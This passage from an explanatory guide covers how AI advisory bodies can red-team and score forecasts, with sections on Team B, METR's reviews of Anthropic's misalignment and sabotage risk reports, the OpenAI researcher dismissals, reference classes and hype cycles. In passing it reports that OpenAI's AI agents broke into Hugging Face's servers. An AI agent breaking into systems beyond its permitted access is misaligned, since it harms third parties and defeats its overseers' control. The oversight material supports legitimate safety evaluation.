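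Team B's established figures debated much younger analysts and by most accounts beat them easily, but this is weak evidence that their forecasts were better. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the choice of Team B's members had in effect predetermined the result. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces. On that question, Team B had been pushing the agencies towards an even larger overestimate.

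Pipes saw no point in adding another optimistic view because he thought Team A already held one. That is a fair defence of any single critic, who may argue only one side, but nobody appointed a team to argue that the agencies were exaggerating the threat. An AI body could easily make the same mistake by recruiting only people who expect AGI within three years because it thinks its forecasts have been too slow, or only skeptics because it is tired of hype.

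Team B's criticism held up better than its forecasts, but it is still better to ask a red team for both a critique that the committee can check now and a probability that someone can score later. Anyone can find faults in a forecast for 2035, and the outcome can't prove a critic wrong if the critic never gave a probability.

### The CIA's Red Cell and the 2004 law

George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, set up the Red Cell immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to think of possibilities that ordinary analysts might miss. It writes short memos and labels them as speculative. In 2010 WikiLeaks published one about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. According to a note on the memo, the Red Cell's job was to provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint.

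The label gives the writers freedom, but it also lets readers enjoy a memo without changing anything. The Red Cell already existed when the agencies wrote their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, but the Senate intelligence committee later found that the agencies had not used their formal mechanisms for challenging groupthink. There is no public evaluation of whether the Red Cell's memos improved decisions, and one would be difficult to do because a "what if" memo usually gives no probability.

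Congress tried to make intelligence agencies challenge their own analysis through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required the new director of national intelligence to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out alternative, or "red-team", analysis, and to name someone to whom analysts could take complaints about bias or political pressure. However, agencies had to do alternative analysis only "as appropriate", and the act did not require anyone to respond to the results.

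Twelve years later, the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques worked. In a small pilot comparison, papers that used the techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes than papers that did not. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those using the techniques were more accurate.

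### The British defence ministry's guidance

The British defence ministry published a *Red Teaming Guide* in 2013 and a *Red Teaming Handbook* in 2021. The guide divides the work into three phases. In the diagnostic phase the team checks facts and assumptions, in the creative phase it looks for alternatives, and in the challenge phase it tests the preferred plan. The ministry warns that red teaming done badly is pointless, and it advises commanders to plan for the red team from the outset, give it clear objectives and let its leader help choose the members.

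There is no public evaluation of whether plans that went through this process turned out better, so the guidance is best read as the advice of experienced practitioners. The point about timing applies well to AI forecasts. A red team that joins after the draft is finished can only argue about the forecast figure, whereas one that joins while the committee is choosing its question can object that "AGI" has no agreed definition, or that the committee is asking about capability when the minister needs to know about adoption.

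### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have begun to invite outside critics too, and their experience shows how much a critic can contribute even while agreeing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means acting on goals their developers did not intend. The argument had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

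METR, the evaluation group whose estimate of AI progress influenced several forecasts, reviewed that argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

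The difference in reasons affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because of good alignment training, the next model may be safe too, but if it is low because the model's capability is limited, the conclusion could fail as soon as a more capable model appears. A committee that recorded only "METR agrees" would miss this. Similarly, two advisers might both give AGI a 10% chance by 2030, one because current methods are reaching their limits and the other because electricity is short. A new power station should change only the second adviser's forecast.

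Earlier in the year, METR had reached a similar verdict on the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. With only that report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but later evidence, including its own tests, supported it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR agreed with the conclusion all three times, so an official who asked only whether it agreed would have missed these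 criticisms.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators would be able to publish their conclusions without a company veto.

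More access for reviewers did not mean that readers saw more of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. A government red team that reads classified or commercial material will face the same problem, and should have at least the same right to tell readers when a finding depends on evidence they can't see.

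*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and too many ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR was willing to call the risk report inadequate, which is evidence that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear. But its reviewers could still share Anthropic's assumptions without noticing. An advisory body that already relies on METR's figures should choose someone else for its red team.

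The most useful precedent for a duty to reply is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was very little risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published it with an internal review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and a written response to both from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues. Readers could see the critics' objections and the answers to them.

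### Protecting people who challenge

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how hard it can be to tell discipline from retaliation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust", that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

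Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the way people talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had weakened a culture of open disagreement.

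Outsiders can't tell who is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted when the news broke that OpenAI did not say what information had changed hands. An employer could issue the same statement whether it had caught a serious leak or wanted to silence a critic. Colleagues can't tell either, so even a justified dismissal can frighten them into silence.

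An advisory body can reduce the problem by writing down, before anyone has a grievance, whom red-team members may talk to, what they may share and who decides doubtful cases. If it wants to remove a member, someone outside the body should first see the evidence and decide whether the member broke the rules. The rules must still allow the body to dismiss members for real leaks, because a minister who expects leaks will keep sensitive papers from the red team. Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks, before the public could see the evidence behind them.

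### A charter that covers both forecasts

The following charter is for a body that advises a government on AI. It combines lessons from these cases, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are starting points.

1. The national audit office appoints five members for two years. Two expect faster AI progress than the body does, two expect slower progress, and the leader has a good record in scored forecasts. The body's chair has no vote on appointments.
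2. The team sends each report to the whole body, the minister and the auditor on the same day. The chair may correct facts but may not delay or edit it.
3. The team may read every paper and draft, and members' private first estimates with the names removed. Staff of any rank may give it evidence in confidence. If a finding depends on evidence the team can't publish, it tells readers so.
4. The team begins work when the body chooses its question. For each major forecast it attacks both the fast case and the slow case, spending equal time on each. Members change sides for the next forecast.
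5. The team gives its own probability for the same question. If it finds no serious fault, it says so and lists what it checked.
6. The body answers every numbered objection within 30 days. It accepts or rejects the objection, or leaves it open, and gives a reason and the evidence that would change its mind. In an emergency the government may act first, but the deadline for the answer still applies.
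7. Nobody may dismiss or demote a member, or end a member's contract early, for a criticism made through the team. An outside adjudicator decides alleged breaches of confidentiality.
8. After two years the auditor scores the forecasts that have come due, checks whether the objections led to any changes, and recommends whether to keep the team.

The first provision does select people for their opinions, but from both sides. A balanced team can still be wrong, since the truth may lie outside the range of its members' views, but it is less likely than Team B to push every forecast the same way. Making members change sides (provision 4) also discourages them from building a reputation on one answer, though a sincere doubter will argue the other side less well.

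To attack both forecasts, the red team asks both advisers the same questions. Suppose one adviser gives a 70% chance that a system will pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI by the end of 2031, and another gives 5% (both numbers are invented). The red team asks each for three probabilities: that AI will by then meet the test's standard of performance in software work; that, if it does, it will also meet the standard in every other mainly non-physical occupation; and that, if it meets both, a company will sell it within the test's cost limit.

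| | Software work | All other non-physical work | Sold within the cost limit | All three | Adviser's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adviser | 80% | 70% | 80% | 45% | 70% |
| Slow adviser | 60% | 40% | 60% | 14% | 5% |

A system passes the test if and only if all three things happen. By the advisers' own answers, the fast adviser's forecast is therefore much too high and the slow adviser's is much too low. The red team can show this without taking a view on AI. The advisers may decide that one of their three answers was wrong and keep their original forecasts, which is legitimate if they explain why. Either way, the committee learns that the advisers differ most on whether success in software will carry over to other office work, and it can call witnesses on that.

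A red team with a written charter costs money and slows things down, so a small body may prefer to hire two outside reviewers for its most important forecast each year. It should still keep the duty to reply, which adds little expense or delay.

### Signs that a red team is failing

The easiest way to tell that a red team was consulted only for show is to check the dates. If the minister announced the policy in March and the red team received the draft in April, its review came too late to shape the policy. A low rate of accepted objections is weaker evidence, because the committee's forecasts may be good. The auditor should read a sample of the rejected objections and judge whether the replies address them.

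Capture is harder to detect, because members of a captured team may sincerely agree with the people they review. An auditor can compare the team's drafts with its final reports and ask who requested each softer phrase. The auditor can also check where former members work now. If most took jobs with the body or the companies it advises on, current members have a reason to soften their criticism. In a team that attacks both forecasts, capture may show up as detailed criticism of one and generalities about the other.

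The auditor can test whether critics were chosen for their conclusions by showing an outsider the list of members before the team starts work and asking the outsider to predict the team's verdict on each question. If the predictions are nearly always right, the committee is learning little from the team that it couldn't have learned from the list. Anyone who had seen the list for Pipes's group could have guessed that it would find the Soviet threat greater than the agencies thought.

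Unanswered reports are the simplest sign to check and probably the most serious. The auditor can take every objection from the past year and look for a dated reply from someone with the authority to change the forecast. An acknowledgement that doesn't address the objection doesn't count. If the replies stop, the auditor should tell the minister at once instead of waiting for the two-year review.

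## Using past technology forecasts without choosing convenient examples

An adviser who expects AI to transform society soon may cite solar power, which grew far faster than official projections. An adviser who doubts it may cite nuclear power, because US officials once expected about ten times as many reactors by 2000 as the country had that year. Both examples are accurate, but each adviser knew the outcome before choosing the example. A committee can avoid this by deciding which past cases count before it looks at how they turned out.

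### From past cases to a starting probability

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that forecasters start with the record of a set of similar cases, now called a reference class, and only then consider what is special about their own case. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg applied the idea to roads and railways, whose planners regularly underestimate costs, and wrote guidance on it for the British transport department in 2004.

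For a technology forecast, the method has five steps:

1. Write down the question, with a date and a test of success.
2. Write a rule for which past cases belong in the class, using only facts that people knew when each forecast was made. "Technologies that a government report called revolutionary" is a usable rule. "Technologies that changed the world" is not, because it selects the successes.
3. List every case that fits the rule, preferably from a document of the time. Memory keeps the internet and loses the technologies that came to nothing.
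4. Count the successes.
5. Adjust the result for differences between the new case and the old ones, stating each difference and how much it matters.

Lists of technologies that were predicted to be important leave out the ones nobody predicted, so surprises need to be counted separately. A committee estimating the chance of any large change from technology, not just from the technology it is discussing, should also check which major changes were missing from the old lists.

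The plain success rate can be a poor estimate when the class is small. If none of ten similar technologies succeeded, the rate is 0%, but an eleventh could still succeed. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the probability as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes and n is the number of cases. It gives 1/12, or about 8%, for no successes in ten, and 4/12, or about 33%, for three in ten.

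### The hype cycle and its tests

Many people in the technology industry use the "hype cycle" to predict how a new technology will fare. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, drew the first one in 1995. In the cycle, a breakthrough attracts publicity and expectations climb to a peak. Early products disappoint, and interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". Then people gradually learn what the technology is good for, and it reaches a "plateau of productivity" with mainstream use. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) offered the curve to businesses as a guide to when to adopt a technology. Gartner says that the cycle often takes three to five years and that some innovations never complete it.

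According to the technology critic David Gerard, Fenn adapted the curve from a graph in a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful. He wanted to help IT departments identify which technologies would last, and did not assume that they all recover. Gerard complains that people now use the curve to excuse failure, particularly in the trough, when they have the least evidence that a recovery is coming.

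Researchers who traced technologies through the hype cycle mostly found that it fitted badly. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and electricity from gasified coal), they also compared Gartner's account with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on an explicit mathematical model, so that analysts could measure where a technology stood. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and also found inconsistencies.

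For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual charts and concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. Mullany thinks people believe in the cycle because they unconsciously improve their memories of old predictions, and because successful technologies are easier to remember than failed ones. Smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already rising from a trough, without having been shown at a peak. According to Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*, Mullany also found that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 early in their adoption.

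The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, despondency and widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into despondency never recover. Railways and the internet completed the sequence. Cloud computing and social media spread without a general bust, while home 3D printers boomed, then slumped and did not recover.

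Not all studies reach these results. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja, which found that most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages. Such counts depend heavily on how loosely the researcher defines a stage, and on whether technologies that vanish from Gartner's charts count as failures or are dropped from the sample. A committee should know how each study made these two choices before using its results.

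A new technology's chance of success is higher than "a fifth", because that figure counts only technologies that complete the whole cycle and leaves out successes such as cloud computing that never had a trough. If The Economist's two estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half of them enter the trough (0.2/0.4), since 40% of those that enter it recover and these make up a fifth of the total. The other half includes the successes that had no trough, but the two figures don't show how much they raise the chance of success.

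The Economist used the count to judge AI. In August 2024 only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down slightly from earlier that year, and the magazine suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. By December 2026 about a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune, though the two surveys may not count exactly the same uses. The magazine's count may well have been right, and it allowed that AI might still revolutionise the world, but its argument was weak in treating AI as a typical member of the class.

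### How promises attract money and agreement

Expectations also change what happens. Sociologists of science study this in a field called the sociology of expectations, the subject of a 2006 editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Forecasters usually treat an expectation as a guess about the future, but these sociologists also study its effects in the present, such as who invests, hires or makes a law because of it.

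Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe two patterns. In a promise–requirement cycle, researchers first make a broad, rather vague promise. Funders and officials turn it into specific requirements, which justify a budget and a project with some protection from competition. The results support a new promise, and the cycle repeats. The gap between promise and product may narrow each time, but it doesn't always. In a hype–disappointment cycle, expectations grow until they suddenly stop attracting money and coordinating people. They can later grow again, in the same form or a different one.

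Agreement about a technology can reinforce itself, as it did among engineers who worked on membranes for filtering liquids and gases in the early 1990s. They wanted to know what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding, and they took their rivals' interest as a reason to join in. Their own work then gave others a reason to do the same. One engineer told a visiting sociologist that membrane technology had to be worth taking into account because someone from a university was now writing its history.

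This resembles an information cascade, except that in technology, following the crowd can change which answer is right. Investors lost fortunes on British railways and on the telecoms companies of the 1990s, yet their money paid for track and fibre-optic cable that people went on using. A committee should therefore treat investment in AI as a cause of progress, because it pays for chips and researchers, but should be much slower to treat it as evidence that the investors are right. A company that spends its own money after seeing private test results may know something useful, but a government that spends because another government did adds no evidence.

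*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that some people are better able to create hype than others, and that charismatic leaders often champion hype. Competitors and sellers of older technology can benefit from disappointment, so a committee should ask who gains from gloomy forecasts as well as optimistic ones.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that people commonly redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened. Interviews with veterans of a technology are therefore a poor basis for a reference class, and it is better to use forecasts dated when they were made.

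### Two cases of excess optimism

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission told President Kennedy to expect about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, a little below the actual figure of about 52. Then orders for reactors boomed in the mid-1960s, and in 1967 the commission raised its forecast for 1980 to about 150 gigawatts, nearly three times the actual figure. By the early 1970s it expected the country to have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000, but there were 104 that year.

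The forecast rested partly on a real trend. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and planners assumed the trend would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed sharply, while reactors took longer to build and cost more than their sellers had said. In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian described how manufacturers and officials had confirmed each other's cost estimates before anyone had much experience of finished plants, and so came to treat their own promises as facts.

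The thousand reactors in the forecast would have put great pressure on uranium supplies, so in 1971 President Nixon gave priority to the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. The government spent more than a billion dollars on a demonstration breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, before Congress stopped funding it in 1983. Utilities eventually cancelled nearly half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered.

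Critics identified the weakness early. Duane Chapman, Timothy Tyrrell and Timothy Mount argued in *Science* in 1972 that rising prices would slow the growth in demand for electricity, and the physicist Thomas Cochran published a detailed critique of the economic case for the breeder in 1974. Officials could read both, but neither changed the programme's direction in time. If the commission had been required to answer numbered objections, it would at least have had to explain why it expected demand to keep doubling even if electricity became more expensive.

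Japan's Fifth Generation project spread excess optimism to other countries. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate languages, using many processors working in parallel on logical statements. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take over the computer industry. The US defence research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million, of which the government paid a little over half.

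Japan spent about $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers were improving so fast that few customers had a reason to buy specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The American programme advanced parallel computing without producing the general machine intelligence it had sought. Alvey got British companies and universities to work together but did not rescue the country's computer industry.

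The three governments' agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been, because the American and British programmes were reactions to the Japanese one, and all three relied heavily on the idea that machines could become intelligent by applying rules to stored knowledge. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in 1983, and a year later Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, argued that the military could not trust such systems in situations their designers had not foreseen. But fear of falling behind made such doubts look like arguments for accepting defeat. Britain could have had good reasons to fund computing research even if Japan failed.

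### Two cases of excess doubt

Ten years before Alvey, Britain had made the opposite mistake. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to assess the field. In his report, which the council published in 1973, Lighthill concluded that no part of AI had produced the impact its researchers had promised. He identified the main obstacle as the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with every step. If a game offers 30 moves at each turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million of six.

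Much of this was a fair account of the past, since AI researchers had promised a great deal in the 1960s, but Lighthill was wrong about where the field would go. He expected useful work on automation to join engineering and useful work on the brain to join biology, leaving little for a separate science of AI. He also treated the combinatorial explosion as a more permanent barrier than it proved to be. Faster hardware and better search enabled IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion in 1997, and later systems learned which possibilities to ignore.

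The council published replies to Lighthill in the same volume, and the BBC televised a debate in which Donald Michie, John McCarthy and Richard Gregory argued against him. McCarthy objected that Lighthill's division of the field left out many AI researchers' goal of understanding intelligent behaviour in general, whether in brains or machines. British support nevertheless shrank to a few universities. Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student in Edinburgh, later moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain. The dissenters got a fair hearing, but their position was weak because they were defending their own grants and had no outsider comparable to Lighthill on their side.

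Lighthill had in effect used a reference class with one member, AI's own past promises. A committee can learn from such a record that a field's leaders exaggerate, but not how fast the field will move when its tools improve.

The International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. For years, its annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would keep installing solar panels at close to the current rate for a long time. Annual installations rose from roughly 8 gigawatts in 2009 to about 100 in 2017 and more than 400 in 2023. Each new edition started from a higher level, but for most of that period the projections flattened out again.

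The agency defends its scenarios by saying that they show what would follow from governments' existing or stated policies and are not forecasts. The distinction is reasonable, and governments did keep strengthening their policies. But many readers used the scenarios as forecasts, and policy explains only part of the error. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that climate researchers use. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

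Greenpeace and the solar industry published much higher scenarios, which came closer to what happened. Officials had some reason to discount them, since one group campaigned for solar power and the other sold it, but the price record supported them. The most effective dissent came from governments that bought panels anyway. German subsidies from 2000 created demand, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet it, and larger production lowered prices. As the sociology of expectations would suggest, the optimists' forecasts helped bring about the growth they predicted, so a country that waited for the official scenarios to improve was relying on others to act.

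These four cases do not show whether technology forecasts are usually too high or too low. Historians remember them because the forecasts were wrong, so the even split between two that were too high and two that were too low is not evidence about AI.

### Records of many forecasts

To estimate how often technology forecasts come true, researchers need a set of forecasts assembled by someone who didn't know the outcomes. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century, including pocket telephones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge all 100. The panel found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but in computing and communications about 80% had. Albright attributed this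 higher rate to decades of exponential improvement and falling costs in those technologies.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Shannon Fye and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts from many sources. Of the nine features it examined, only the forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Expert judgment was better for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Predicted dates were too early about as often as too late, which is evidence against the assumption that technologists always exaggerate.

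*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, 2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Predictions about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than predictions about physical effects, such as those of weapons.

All three studies found that forecasts did better when they concerned computing or information. Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data. Albright's explanation is plausible, but it came after the results were known. Also, "computing" and "steadily improving" are different classes that happened to overlap in this period. Solar panels improved steadily but are not computers, and the Fifth Generation's backers expected general machine intelligence in the 1980s, a computing forecast that failed.

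Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, doubted in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that records of this kind show much about how well people can predict the distant future. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and few include probabilities. A forecaster may have been right 80% of the time by choosing easy questions, or only 30% of the time because they were describing long shots. Some forecasters were trying to inspire people or sell something. These are strong objections to using hit rates to measure skill. They matter less if a committee only wants to know how often the developments that experts called very likely actually happened. Even then, the answer applies only to similar lists, and a list by different authors might have done better or worse.

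### A worked estimate

Suppose that in December 2026 a committee asks whether, by the end of 2031, AI agents will be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person a year of full-time work. The members consider two reference classes, which lead to very different forecasts.

The committee uses Kahn and Wiener's list as its class of heralded technologies. It takes 45% as a round figure for "fewer than half". The old forecasts had 33 years to come true and this one has five, so the committee halves the odds. A probability of 45% corresponds to odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Halving that gives 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 29%.

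The other class is technologies that were already improving on a measured trend. François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer tested this approach on the cost records of 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated progress as a steady trend with random shocks and found that the resulting forecasts were wrong by about as much as the method led them to expect. In its simplest form, the variance of the forecast error is

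σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term adds up τ independent yearly shocks. The second reflects doubt about the trend itself. The average of m changes has variance σ²/m, and an error in it accumulates over τ years, so its variance grows with τ².

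The rest of the example uses invented figures, in which agents can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one day. Over the past five years, the length of task they can handle has doubled twice a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. The target is tasks that take a working year, or about 250 days, which is about eight doublings away because 2⁸ is 256. If the trend continued, task length would double ten times in the next five years, two more than needed. The variance of the forecast error is 0.64 × (5 + 25/5), or 6.4, so the standard deviation is about 2.5 doublings. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of reaching the target in five years is about 79%.

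The committee then halves the odds again, which lowers the probability from 79% to 65%, because researchers measure the trend on tidy tasks with clear tests of success, while year-long projects involve changing instructions and other people.

| Reference class | Starting probability | Stated difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heralded technologies | 45% | Five years to come true instead of 33 | 29% |
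| Technologies improving on a measured trend | 79% | Real projects are messier than the tests | 65% |

Changing the class moved the answer by 36 points, more than either adjustment did. If the members think the trend class is twice as relevant, they can weight the results two to one and get 53%. They should show the minister all three figures, because the minister can't tell from 53% alone that it depends mainly on the choice of class.

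There is a good case for giving the trend more weight here, because it measures the quantity in question and shows how fast that quantity has been changing, while Kahn and Wiener's list mixes technologies that had barely started with others that were already improving. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, argues that AI also differs from earlier bubbles in its proven capabilities and the substantial revenue of its leading companies. It cites a figure from OpenAI that the price of AI models fell by 99% in 18 months, a drop that took solar power about 40 years. That is a fall of about 95% a year, against 11% for solar. The comparison is striking, but it comes from a company that sells AI models, and a cheaper model isn't necessarily more capable.

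People can also choose the trend class for convenience. They tend to keep long price records for technologies that survived, which makes trends look more durable than they are. A fair class would include trends that slowed or stopped. For example, growth in American electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, airliners stopped getting faster after the 1960s except for a few supersonic aircraft, and processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. The committee should also check that it would have used the same rule if AI had been improving slowly.

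Both rows concern capability. An estimate of AI's impact on society would need further reference classes, such as how long organisations took to reorganise around electric motors or computers.

### If AI has no precedent

Someone who expects transformative AI may object that no earlier technology could do the work of its own inventors, so no reference class applies. A skeptic could use the same argument, saying that no earlier technology tried to reproduce intelligence, so past success with simpler machines proves nothing.

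If the objection were completely right, neither of them would have a forecast. With no past cases, Laplace's rule gives 50%, which only expresses ignorance. People who reject every reference class usually rely on another one without saying so, such as the history of evolution or of economic growth. Fisher and Severini mention an early example. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled, later extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

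AI's effect on its own development is a better argument than a general claim of novelty, because it is based on a specific mechanism. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability speeds up research by 60%, because AI does more of the work, but the next doubling needs 30% more research, because the easy discoveries are gone. Each doubling then takes about 81% as long as the one before (1.3/1.6). If the first takes six months, the second takes about 4.9 months and the third about 4.0. If the two percentages are reversed, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is still speeding up research.

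The accelerating version can't continue for ever. Its doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to 6/(1 − 0.8125), or 32 months, by which point capability would be infinite. Something would have to slow progress before then, such as the supply of chips, the time experiments take or work that AI still can't do. Fisher and Severini cite research by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues suggesting that slow innovation in one sector can hold back others that depend on it. But if the limit arrived only after ten fast doublings, a government would still face very different AI from today's.

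Computer chips are a partial precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design better ones. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better tools helped sustain the trend but didn't speed it up. AI could break this pattern if it replaces researchers as well as helping them, because companies can add copies of a program much faster than they can train engineers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate is evidence of acceleration, but a recent trend may already include some of it, so a committee should avoid counting it twice.

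The committee can put the objection into its estimate. In the worked example, before the adjustment for messy projects, doubling the pace of progress would raise the chance of success from 79% to more than 99%. Halving the pace would lower it to about 12%. If the members give each of these a 25% chance and give the existing trend 50%, the result is about 67%:

0.25 × 99.9% + 0.5 × 79% + 0.25 × 12% ≈ 67%

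Giving equal weight to a faster and a slower pace has lowered the forecast, because a success rate that starts at 79% has more room to fall than to rise. Doing the same for a harder target, such as projects that would take a skilled person 50 years, would raise the forecast. An adviser who says that AI is unprecedented should therefore say which of the three probabilities this changes, and by how much.

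## Writing forecasts that can be checked, and scoring them

A committee that settles on a probability of 53% or 67% can learn how good its forecasts are only if someone can later determine whether each event happened. "AI will be transformative by 2035" is too vague for that. In 2036, one adviser could point to hospitals that depend on AI and say the forecast came true, while another could point to ordinary growth figures and say it didn't.

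### From a slogan to dated questions

The committee can replace the claim with questions about what AI can do, how much people use it and what changes as a result. Each question needs resolution criteria, a rule fixed in advance that settles whether the event happened. Here is one possible set:

| Kind | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, near | By the end of 2027, will an AI model succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours? | METR's published measurements, or those of a successor the committee names now |
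| Capability, distant | By the end of 2035, will a commercial system pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI? | A majority vote of a named expert panel in January 2036 |
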